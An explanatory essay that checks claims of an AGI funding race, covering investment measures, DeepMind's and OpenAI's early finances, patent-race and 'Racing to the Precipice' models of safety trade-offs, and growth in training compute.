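# Investment in companies that aim at superintelligence, and what it shows about a race

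## The claim and how investment is counted

In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times about companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. He wrote that DeepMind, a London start-up with this aim, received $23 million in 2012. By 2023 he counted "at least eight organisations raising $20bn of investment cumulatively in 2023". He inferred that the contest between a few companies had sped up sharply, and that money was driving it for now. The sums have kept growing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed in October 2026 for a share sale that could raise as much as $100 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). That maximum is five times Hogarth's total for 2023.

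Hogarth knew the field well, having backed more than 50 AI start-ups since 2014, including Anthropic, and co-written an annual survey called State of AI. Al-Sibai noted in *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God* that Hogarth counted himself among the people he was warning about. He said he would stop investing in companies that added to the race, and he asked governments to regulate them. In June 2023 the British government made him chair of its new AI taskforce. According to the UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he then sold his shares in Anthropic and in two smaller AI companies, Conjecture and Lakera, at their June 2023 price, so that he could not profit from later gains. His warning is somewhat more credible because it ran against his own holdings, but the figures still need checking.

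### The arithmetic

Dividing $20 billion by $23 million gives a factor of about 870. If funding grew at a constant rate over the 11 years, it multiplied by 870^(1/11) ≈ 1.85 each year, which is 85% annual growth, or a doubling every 13 to 14 months. The constant rate is an assumption, because two data points can't show how funding changed between them.

*AGI Research* (Javaheri, 2024), a brief for the market-data company PitchBook, puts venture funding for a wider set of companies at $701 million in 2018, $67 million in 2020, $1.5 billion in 2022 and $16.6 billion in 2023. Funding grew by an average of 88% a year from 2018 to 2023, very near Hogarth's rate, but more than sixfold a year from 2020 to 2023. There were so few deals in the early years that one large round more or less can greatly change the calculated growth rate.

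Hogarth's phrase "cumulatively in 2023" could also mean either that the eight organisations raised $20 billion within that year or that they had raised $20 billion in total by then. The essay appeared in April, when most of the year was still to come, so the running total seems the more natural reading. But on that reading, he was comparing one year's income for DeepMind with a total raised over several years. The table shows how different corrections change the growth rate.

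| Comparison | Factor | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth's figures as he gave them: $23m (2012), $20bn (2023) | 870 | 85% | 13 to 14 months |
| One year against one year: $23m (2012), PitchBook's $16.6bn (2023) | 720 | 82% | 14 months |
| The same, ending with the last full year before the essay: $1.5bn (2022) | 65 | 52% | 20 months |
| Total against total: DeepMind's $61.3m (by 2014), $20bn (2023) | 330 | 90% | 13 months |
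| Average per organisation: $23m (2012), $2.5bn (2023) | 109 | 53% | 19 to 20 months |

The $61.3 million is PitchBook's figure for all the money DeepMind ever raised. It must date from before Google bought the company in 2014, because DeepMind has not needed outside investors since. Using this figure cuts the factor by more than half but slightly raises the annual rate, because it also shortens the period.

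The last row is the most relevant to what Hogarth wanted to show. He compared one company, DeepMind, with eight organisations, so the factor of roughly 870 combines growth in the number of organisations with growth in the money behind each one. There were eight times as many organisations, and on average each had about 109 times DeepMind's money. (He wrote "at least eight", so the true average may be lower.) A race could involve either kind of growth. Even on the slower readings, funding grew by half every year for a decade, so the broad claim of very fast growth still holds.

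### Which companies count

Counting AGI companies requires a definition of AGI, and definitions differ. Hogarth defined it as a computer system that can generate new scientific knowledge and perform any task that humans can. Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, described a machine that understands the world at least as well as a human does. Javaheri defined it as a system that can do any intellectual task a human can and could automate most economically valuable work. A system might automate most of that work and still produce no new science, so two companies can both claim to pursue AGI while working towards different things.

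Superintelligence, the step beyond AGI, is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Hogarth called it "God-like AI" and switched fairly freely between that term and AGI in his essay. Javaheri treats AGI as the stage before superintelligence.

An AGI company is one whose stated aim is to build AGI or superintelligence. This test is easy to apply but a little unreliable, because any company can state such an aim, and doing so may help it attract investors. PitchBook's broad set of 74 companies includes the non-profit Allen Institute and Databricks, a company best known for data software. Databricks had raised $4.2 billion, or about 11% of the total raised by the ten best-funded companies on the list.

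Counts of funding rounds also miss some of the largest efforts. Google DeepMind has the same aim it had as a start-up, but it gets Sifted's two main items, money and hardware, from its parent company and sells no shares of its own. Meta likewise pays for its AI work from company-wide funds. In October 2026 it was seeking to raise up to $95 billion, but no database of start-up rounds can assign a share of that to AGI. Hogarth's series therefore has a break in it, because DeepMind makes up all of the 2012 figure but its 2023 spending cannot appear in any count of funding rounds. Yet Hogarth named DeepMind and OpenAI as the two companies whose competition defined the era.

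Other measures are much broader. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025. That figure covers many kinds of AI businesses, most of which have no plan to build AGI, so comparing it with Hogarth's $20 billion would greatly exaggerate the growth.

### What the sums measure

Press reports use at least six kinds of figure for "investment in AI", and adding them together gives a meaningless total. In an invented example, a lab called Alder sells new shares, amounting to a tenth of the company, to a chip maker for $1 billion. The chip maker promises $2 billion more if Alder meets sales targets. Alder contracts to rent $5 billion of computing from a cloud company over five years. The cloud company spends $4 billion on a data centre, including $3 billion on the chip maker's chips. Last month Alder's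 customers paid it $50 million.

| Measure | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Equity raised | $1bn | Cash that Alder has received for new shares |
| Committed capital | $3bn | That cash, plus $2bn that may never arrive |
| Valuation | $10bn | The price of a tenth of the shares, times ten |
| Purchase commitment | $5bn | Rent that Alder will owe over five years |
| Capital expenditure (capex) | $4bn | The cloud company's spending on the data centre |
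| Run rate | $0.6bn | One month's sales, times twelve |

The column adds up to $23.6 billion, but Alder has received only $1 billion from investors. The sum counts the equity twice, because it is also part of the committed capital, and it includes the valuation, which is a price for the whole company that nobody has paid. The same money can also be counted again as it moves between companies. Alder spends the chip maker's $1 billion on its first year's rent, the cloud company puts the rent towards chips, and the chip maker gets its $1 billion back as sales. A tally that includes Alder's share sale, Alder's contract and the cloud company's data centre therefore counts that $1 billion three times.

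Real firms are connected in much the same way. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) explains that a data centre is a cloud company's product, probably an AI lab's largest input cost, and a chip manufacturer's main source of demand. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, invested in Elon Musk's xAI, whose Colossus computer runs on 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Amazon owns part of Anthropic, sells it chips and rents it cloud computing. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that such an arrangement removes all discipline on spending, since a large computing bill is both revenue for the investor and a reason to value the lab more highly. That seems too strong while outside customers are paying. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure.

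These arrangements are usually called "circular deals". *Nvidia halts plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI after talks collapse* (Turner, 2026) defines the term as a company investing in a business that buys its product. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the charge "ridiculous", arguing that such investments are a small part of what AI companies will need to raise. He may well be right about their size, but adding the investment to the resulting order still counts the same money twice.

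Counting announced investments causes a different problem, because the plans can shrink. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Nvidia would invest in ten instalments of $10 billion, and OpenAI would buy millions of its processors in return. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later denied that this was a commitment (Wu, 2026, *Pledge to invest $100 bn in OpenAI was 'never a commitment': Nvidia*). By late February, a share purchase of up to $30 billion was replacing the plan, according to Kumar in *Why Nvidia scrapped its $100 bn OpenAI deal for a $30bn investment*. Nobody had broken a contract, but a list of AI investments from the previous autumn that included the full $100 billion would have been at least $70 billion too high.

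Guarantees can mislead in the same way. In 2026, Nvidia agreed to a guarantee of up to $105 billion for data centres in Ohio. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, explains that it covers the value of the data centres and not OpenAI's rent. Nvidia has not invested or spent that sum. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) sorts such figures by legal standing: signed or filed contracts, announced agreements, letters of intent, and analysts' totals. The totals of $800 billion and $1.15 trillion for the whole web of deals mix items with very different legal standing.

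Published totals of Anthropic's spending commitments differ by more than a factor of two, even though they draw on the company's own filing. Bloomberg counted $417 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments since the end of 2025. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives more than $500 billion, with six partners over a decade. A New York Times tally in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reaches $807 billion by including agreements that depend on conditions, such as how much capacity suppliers deliver. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives $900.9 billion including leases, and mentions a further $150 billion to $175 billion without fixed dollar amounts. These totals may all be correct, since they differ in what they include and probably in which version of the prospectus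 the reporters had. All of them count money that Anthropic expects to pay out, mostly in later years.

News sources also differ on how much money has been paid and how much is only promised. The Hindustan Times reports that Amazon is investing about $18 billion in Anthropic, with up to $15 billion more to follow if conditions are met. Daily Sabah reports at least $13 billion, with up to $20 billion to follow. Both come to $33 billion.

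A run rate is easier to interpret, as long as readers don't mistake it for a year's revenue. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives Anthropic's July 2026 run rate as over $65 billion and its second-quarter revenue as a little over $11.5 billion. Four quarters at that level would total about $46 billion. The run rate is higher, as one would expect for a company growing this fast, and third-quarter revenue was in line with it. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, which leaves nearly $17 billion for the third quarter, or about $67 billion annualised.

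Valuations depend on guesses about the future. PitchBook (2026) estimated that valuing Anthropic at $965 billion meant assuming revenue of between $345 billion and $450 billion in 2030. A rising valuation can also appear as a loss. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, and $72.4 billion of it came from notes that investors can swap for shares and similar instruments, mainly because these had become more valuable as the company did. Hardly any of this was cash leaving the business.

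### What would make it a race

Even if someone fixed all of these problems and had a clean series showing that money going into AGI companies rose every year, Hogarth's conclusion would need more evidence. In a race, rivals want the same prize, each spends more because the others do, and they give up something else, such as safety, to move faster. A total records how much companies raised or spent, but not why they did so or what they gave up.

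From his conversations with people in the industry, Hogarth drew three motives: they believed that AGI would do great good, they thought the world would be better off if their own organisation controlled it, and they wanted to go down in history. Control and fame are prizes for whoever gets there first, but a company can do good without being first, and it can also make money if the market has room for several suppliers. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude to their cloud customers while offering models that compete with it. Investors would put in more money each year whether they expected a large market with many sellers or a single winner.

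The evidence that countries are competing for the same prize can be even weaker. In a submission to the United Nations, the Millennium Project concludes that a "Great AGI Race" is under way. It bases this partly on a remark by Vladimir Putin and partly on China's 2017 AI plan, though it acknowledges that the plan does not use the term AGI.

To tell whether companies spend in response to their rivals, we would need to know what they would have spent otherwise, such as whether Google would have spent less if OpenAI had. Growing demand can raise spending across an industry even if no company reacts to another. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier, and a company growing that fast would want more computing even if it had no competitors. Cheap capital could also raise spending at every lab at once. Decisions that follow a rival's move are better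 evidence. In April 2023 Google announced the merger of its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, which Sifted attributed to the advance of OpenAI and other competitors. This case is suggestive, but it concerns how Google organised its researchers and doesn't show how much it spent on them.

The harm to safety is the hardest to see in financial data. Hogarth pointed to staffing. By his count, about 2% of DeepMind's staff and 7% of OpenAI's worked in 2021 on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match human intentions. Those shares might have been just as small without any rivals. Max Tegmark, who organised an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in building the largest systems, made a more direct claim. The Guardian (2023) reported his explanation that no company stopped because executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom". Tegmark was campaigning for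 the pause, so his account of other people's motives needs support from what the companies did. Their conduct has been mixed. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, and that it disclosed the delay in the same filing that set out its hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments.

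## The first companies and the first models of a race, 2010 to 2017

### DeepMind's first investors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in September 2010, when few investors thought AGI was worth funding. The company had no business plan. According to *Two great recent startup stories* (2025), a blog post that reconstructs the list of shareholders, most venture capitalists did not invest, and much of the early money came from the United States.

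DeepMind's founders met their first large backer through the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI. According to *Book Review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg introduced Hassabis there to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky then introduced both men to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley. In Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, Hassabis recalled that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and that the founders had to persuade him that London was good enough.

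*Book review*, another review of the same book, says Thiel was interested partly because the idea was unpopular and he liked bets that few others would make. By late 2012 he had decided against investing more, because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds the second reason bizarre for 2012, which seems fair. But an investor who stops investing because a field is becoming popular isn't behaving like someone in a race.

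Elon Musk also bought shares in DeepMind and held about 3% of the company by the time of its sale. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, joined the board in January 2012, according to filings at Companies House, the British company register. Some of the people involved already thought AGI could be very dangerous. Hogarth quotes Legg as calling AI the "number one risk for this century" in 2011. So DeepMind's founders and early backers had reasons to pursue or fear AGI that didn't depend on a competitor. By Hogarth's count, there was no other AGI start-up in 2012.

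### Checking the $23 million

Hogarth's starting figure can be checked against the share premium in DeepMind's accounts. The share premium is the money investors have paid for shares beyond their face value, which was only £1,058 for all the shares at the end of 2012. The premium was just under £2 million in DeepMind's *Unaudited Financial Statements* (2012), and DeepMind (2014) gave the figures for the next two balance sheets.

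| Date of accounts | Share premium | Added since the previous accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2011 | £1,986,176 | £1,986,176 |
| 31 December 2012 | £16,715,682 | £14,729,506 |
| 31 December 2013 | £41,399,286 | £24,683,604 |

At the exchange rate of the time, about $1.58 to the pound, £14.7 million was $23.3 million, which supports Hogarth's figure. The date is slightly imprecise. Some of the money may have been raised in the last days of 2011, because the second set of accounts covers 15 months and Companies House lists share issues on 28 December 2011, 31 January 2012 and 24 February 2012. The accountants had not audited these figures, but the blog post's table of shareholders gives nearly the same amounts: £2 million, £15 million and £25 million.

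The $23 million was one of three rounds, and the next was larger. If Hogarth had started from the £24.7 million of 2013, or roughly $39 million, his factor of 870 would have fallen to about 520, but annual growth would have risen from 85% to 87%.

### The sale to Google and its cost afterwards

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. BusinessLive's *Google’s DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount* (2020) gives the price as £400 million, and Pulse gives it as about $600 million. Either way, Google paid around ten times what investors had put in. Thiel's Founders Fund owned about 27% of the shares, more than any single founder but less than the three founders together. Pulse estimates that the fund received $164 million from the sale.

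DeepMind had £32 million in the bank at the end of 2013 and had lost £6.6 million that year, so at that rate the cash would have lasted almost five years. According to *Book review*, Hassabis had little enthusiasm for joining Google, but he disliked spending his time on fundraising and felt short of money for what he wanted to do. DeepMind's later losses support his view that it needed more money. It lost £54.3 million in 2015, including £44.3 million of payroll and related costs, and at that rate £32 million would have lasted about seven months.

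The losses understate what DeepMind cost after the sale. DeepMind's *Report and Financial Statements* (2020) explained that the company's turnover was payment from other companies in the group that owns Google, called Alphabet since 2015. These payments reduced DeepMind's loss without making Alphabet any richer, so running costs are a better measure. Adding the turnover and the loss, both from BNN Bloomberg, gives an estimate of running costs for 2017 and 2018; DeepMind published the figures for the other years.

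| Year | Turnover | Profit or loss | Running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54m | −£302m | about £357m |
| 2018 | £103m | −£470m | about £573m |
| 2019 | £266m | −£477m | £717m |
| 2023 | £1,527m | +£113m | £1,391m |
| 2024 | £1,325m | +£174m | £1,114m |

DeepMind's costs in 2019 were about 109 times its loss in 2013, when it had little or no revenue, and had more than doubled each year on average. For comparison, MacSurfer's *Alphabet’s DeepMind lost $572 million last year. What does it mean?* puts the cost of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, at about $1 billion a year.

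In 2019 Google also cancelled £1.1 billion that it had lent DeepMind to cover the earlier losses, so the cancellation was not an additional cost. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2021) records its first profit, £44 million. DeepMind made that profit because other Alphabet companies paid it more for its research, so the figure doesn't show whether outside customers were paying for AGI.

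DeepMind's accounts have become a poor guide to Google's spending. According to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, other Alphabet companies employ all of its staff, and its costs fell that year because those companies billed it less. The 2023 merger with Google Brain did not affect the British company's operations, so its accounts probably leave out much of what Google DeepMind now does.

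### OpenAI and the billion-dollar pledge

OpenAI's founders announced it as a non-profit on 11 December 2015 (Future of Life Institute, 2015). Its backers included Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud business. According to the announcement, they had committed a total of $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction of this in the next few years".

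Most of that money never arrived. OpenAI (2024) reported that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OpenAI published these numbers during a legal dispute with Musk, so it had an interest in making his share look small, but other evidence is consistent with them. TechStory reports that tax filings show $133.2 million in donations up to 2021, with nothing from YC Research, one of the named donors. PBS (2026) puts Musk's contribution at about $38 million.

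The donations came to about 13% of the pledge. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, Musk wrote in 2023 that he had donated $100 million, but he claimed less in court in 2026, when OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on how much he had actually paid. OpenAI (2024) says the billion-dollar figure came from Musk, who wanted the founders to announce a commitment of that size.

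OpenAI remained much smaller than DeepMind, the company its founders were worried about. Fortune (2026) reports that the non-profit listed $51 million in expenses for 2018, the last full year before it set up a profit-making arm. DeepMind's loss that year was $572 million, more than eleven times OpenAI's expenses. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk testified that OpenAI was meant to offset Google, which had the money, the computers and the talent.

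DeepMind and OpenAI, the two sides of the supposed contest, also shared backers. Thiel and Musk had owned parts of DeepMind before they supported OpenAI, and OpenAI later named Tallinn as a new donor. These backers, at least, can't have funded OpenAI to protect their stakes in DeepMind, because Google had already bought it.

### When a rival's spending raises one's own

Economists studied contests like this long before anyone funded an AGI company. In a patent race, several firms look for the same invention, and the first to find it takes the whole prize. Two early models, Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) and a reformulation by Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980), make opposite predictions about how a firm reacts when its rivals try harder.

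In both models a firm can't know when it will succeed, but spending more raises its success rate h, which is its chance of a breakthrough per year. Call the combined success rate of its rivals a, the interest rate r and the prize V. The expected value today of being first is then hV/(r + a + h). The models differ in when the firm pays:

- In Loury's model it pays an amount x once, at the start, so its expected profit is hV/(r + a + h) − x.
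- In Lee and Wilde's model it pays x every year until somebody wins, so its expected profit is (hV − x)/(r + a + h).

In Loury's model, stronger rivals lower the firm's best level of spending whenever a + r is greater than h. This is always true between equally matched firms, because the rivals' combined rate is then at least as high as the firm's own. The firm can't recover the money whether it wins or loses, and stronger rivals make the spending less likely to pay off. In Lee and Wilde's model, stronger rivals raise the firm's best level of spending as long as it expects to make a profit. A firm with weak rivals can work slowly and cheaply and still win the prize eventually. A firm with strong rivals must hurry to have much of a chance, and it won't bear the higher costs for long because the race will end soon.

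An invented example shows the difference. The prize is 1, the interest rate is 10%, and a success rate of h costs h². The table gives the firm's most profitable success rate.

| Rivals' combined success rate | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm pays once, at the start | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Firm pays every year | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

A company developing AI has both kinds of cost. Buying a data centre is closer to Loury's case, while salaries and computing rented by the month are closer to Lee and Wilde's. It therefore isn't safe to assume that each firm spends more because the others do, even if they all want the same prize.

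Total spending can also be higher than is best for society. Suppose an invention is worth $100 million and one firm would develop it even without competition. An equally good rival would have a 50% chance of winning, so it is willing to spend up to $50 million to enter. If its entry brings the invention forward by a few months, which might be worth $5 million to society, up to $45 million of its spending is wasted. The rival counts the prize it takes from the first firm as a gain, but for society that is only a transfer. In Loury's model, this leads firms to spend too much, and free entry can bring in too many firms.

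Inventors can also invest too little when they capture only part of the value of what they invent. A drug company, for example, may earn much less from a cure than the cure is worth to patients. Whether AI companies overspend therefore depends partly on how much of the benefit goes to their customers, and partly on any harm that falls on other people.

In two papers of 1985 and 1987, Christopher Harris and John Vickers extended these models to races in which a firm has to complete several steps and everyone can see who is ahead. In the 1985 model, which leaves out luck, a firm that falls far enough behind gives up, and the leader can then go at its own pace. In the 1987 model, which includes luck, both firms try hardest when they are close together, and the leader tries harder than the follower.

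Simple arithmetic explains most of this. Suppose each step is equally likely to go to either firm. If both need two more steps, each has a 50% chance of winning, and completing the next step raises that to 75%. If the leader needs one step and the follower needs five, the follower's chance is 1 in 32, and completing a step raises it only to 1 in 16. An extra step therefore adds 25 percentage points to a firm's chance in a level race, but only about 3 to the chance of a firm that is far behind. It also adds only about 3 points to the leader's chance, which was already 31 in 32. The leader still has more reason to try than the follower, because the follower would have four more steps to pay for even after a success.

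### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which firms can cause a disaster, whereas firms in the patent-race models can waste money but not cause a disaster. The three worked at or with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which published the paper. Like many of DeepMind's early supporters, they had read Yudkowsky, and they cite him on the dangers of AI.

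In the model, n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

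A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability μ also matters, because safety can lower a score by at most 1. If μ is large, the more skilled team usually wins, and a team gains little by cutting safety. If μ is small, a reckless team can easily overtake a better one.

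The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases that differ in what the teams know.

In the no-information case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams therefore choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case lower safety adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety.

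With **private information**, each team knows its own capability x but not the others'. The same trade-off between gain and risk gives s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. The most capable team always wins. Weak teams take the greatest risks because they rarely win and so have less to lose.

In the public-information case, all teams know each other's capabilities, so the result depends only on the gap in capability between the best team and the second best, which the paper writes as Δ.

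The last result is easy to derive for two teams. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower is behind by Δ, so to win it must choose a safety level just below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with probability of about s − Δ, and that is also what winning is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The follower prefers to overtake when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ/e.

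The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so it chooses s = Δ/e. If Δ is at least e, the leader can choose complete safety.

With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and enmity of e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. At e = 0.5 it chooses 0.4, and the chance is 60%. The follower has no reason to undercut the leader in this second case, because winning with a safety level of 0.2 is worth 0.2 to it, the same as accepting the leader's success (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). At e = 0.2 the same lead would allow complete safety. Lower enmity reduces the chance of disaster even though neither team has become more capable.

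If the lead itself is random, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these average chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

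Less enmity and a larger role for skill both make the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but under private information they can make it slightly safer when skill matters a lot. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

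More surprisingly, the teams are always safest when they know nothing. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to reality, because AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. AI companies now publish test scores with each new system, which has moved them some way towards public information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that makes the race more dangerous than it was in 2013.

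The size of these risks shouldn't be taken literally. A level race under public information (Δ = 0) always ends in disaster largely because the model gives victory to the higher score, however small the difference. In an invented variant with two teams and e = 1, equal scores give each team an even chance of winning, and every 0.1 of extra score adds 10 percentage points. Each team chooses the safety level s that maximises s times its chance of winning. Two level teams both choose s = 0.5, and half of their races end in disaster. With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses 0.57 and the follower 0.43. The lead lowers the overall risk only from 50% to 49%, compared with a fall from 100% to 80% in the original model.

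In later work, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models the rivals as states that compete for a risky technology. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, returns to how knowledge about capabilities affects the risks that rivals take. Both papers matter for the claim about countries, because a state may have different reasons from a company to fear a rival's success, and may know less about what that rival can do.

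A more serious gap for Hogarth's argument is that *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out money. Teams receive their capability by chance and can't buy more. If funding raises capability, then under public information its effect on safety depends on who gets it. Money for the leader widens Δ and lets it be more careful, while the same sum for the second-best team narrows Δ and makes the leader cut its precautions. Total investment, which Hogarth measured, would be the same in both cases.

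### What the models predict

If companies are racing in Lee and Wilde's sense, a firm's yearly spending should rise after a rival gets ahead or spends more, even when the firm's own sales and borrowing costs haven't changed. This is hard to tell apart from a response to growing demand when the rival's success also shows that the market is larger than anyone thought, because a new product can then make every firm both more optimistic and more worried.

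Harris and Vickers' models allow a more specific test. They predict that spending will be highest when the best systems are about equally good, and that firms that fall far behind will cut back, leave or look for a different market. A boom in demand alone wouldn't produce this pattern, because even a weak supplier can grow when customers want more than the leaders can deliver.

The public-information case predicts that a leader will shorten its testing or release a system earlier when a rival catches up, and become more careful again when it pulls ahead. Testing times and delayed releases are easier to observe than enmity, but they can change for other reasons, such as better testing tools or a new law. So the timing of a change relative to a rival's progress matters most.

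DeepMind's early accounts only weakly support the idea of a race. Its annual loss grew about eightfold between 2013 and 2015, but OpenAI was founded only three weeks before the end of that period. Some rivalry may still have contributed to the growth, since Facebook had also been interested in buying DeepMind and most of the 2015 loss was payroll.

OpenAI's founding fits the patent-race models badly. In those models, a newcomer with so much less money than Google would stay out if it only wanted the prize. Enmity explains it better, because Musk's complaint was about who would control AGI, and people who care strongly about that may enter even when their chances are poor. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Musk and Altman had also agreed to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team with no rivals has no reason to cut safety. Adding a second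 team with e = 1 and μ = 1 raises the chance of disaster from zero to at least 50%. The model assumes that the newcomer values safety no more than the first team does, which OpenAI's founders would have disputed.

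## How money became a way to buy capability, 2018 to 2022

Unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, real AI companies can buy capability, because more computation, or compute, has generally produced better AI models. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers worked out how fast the use of compute was growing, what it cost, and how much a given amount improved a model. They count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication.

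### "AI and Compute" and the replies

In *AI and compute* (May 2018), OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. (Training adjusts a model's parameters, its internal numbers, until its outputs fit the data.) The main chart shows a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, to AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go in 2017. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law for computer chips, would have given only a sevenfold increase.

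Amodei and Hernandez estimated training compute in two ways. The first was to count operations. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times, at 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Each step is two operations, and learning from an image takes about three times as much computation as classifying it, so the total is about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The second was to multiply the hardware's speed by its running time. AlexNet trained on two graphics chips for five or six days, and at an assumed third of their top speed, this gives nearly the same total. The researchers aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is enough to measure a 300,000-fold change.

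Better chips explained part of the growth in compute, but OpenAI attributed it mainly to researchers, who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. The largest runs still used hardware that cost less than $10 million, so there was plenty of room to spend more. But some important work needed far less compute. The first transformer, the network design behind later language models, used about one twenty-thousandth as much as AlphaGo Zero.

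Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, replied that nobody could pay for this pace for long. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and assumed that computing became ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years. The largest run would then cost ten times as much every 1.1 to 1.4 years. If a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one run, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, it would reach its limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The United States government could last five or six years if it spent $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, as it had at the peak of the Manhattan Project. Far cheaper chips might stretch that to ten. (Carey's sum contains a small slip. His own inputs give a private limit of 3.5 to 4.2 years.)

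Carey was right that the pace would end, but it ended long before anyone ran out of money. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison in which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, needed only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. It also cites an estimated training cost of $4.6 million, less than 1/4,000 of Carey's private ceiling. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run of March 2023 would have used about 4,500 times as much as GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month.

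Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, offers a likelier reason for the slowdown. Early experiments were small compared with the computing power that already existed, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large, purpose-built clusters of chips, which take time to build. Epoch isn't confident in this explanation, but it fits the low prices of the time better than Carey's does. In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, argued that the growth couldn't last because of the limited supply of AI chips as well as cost.

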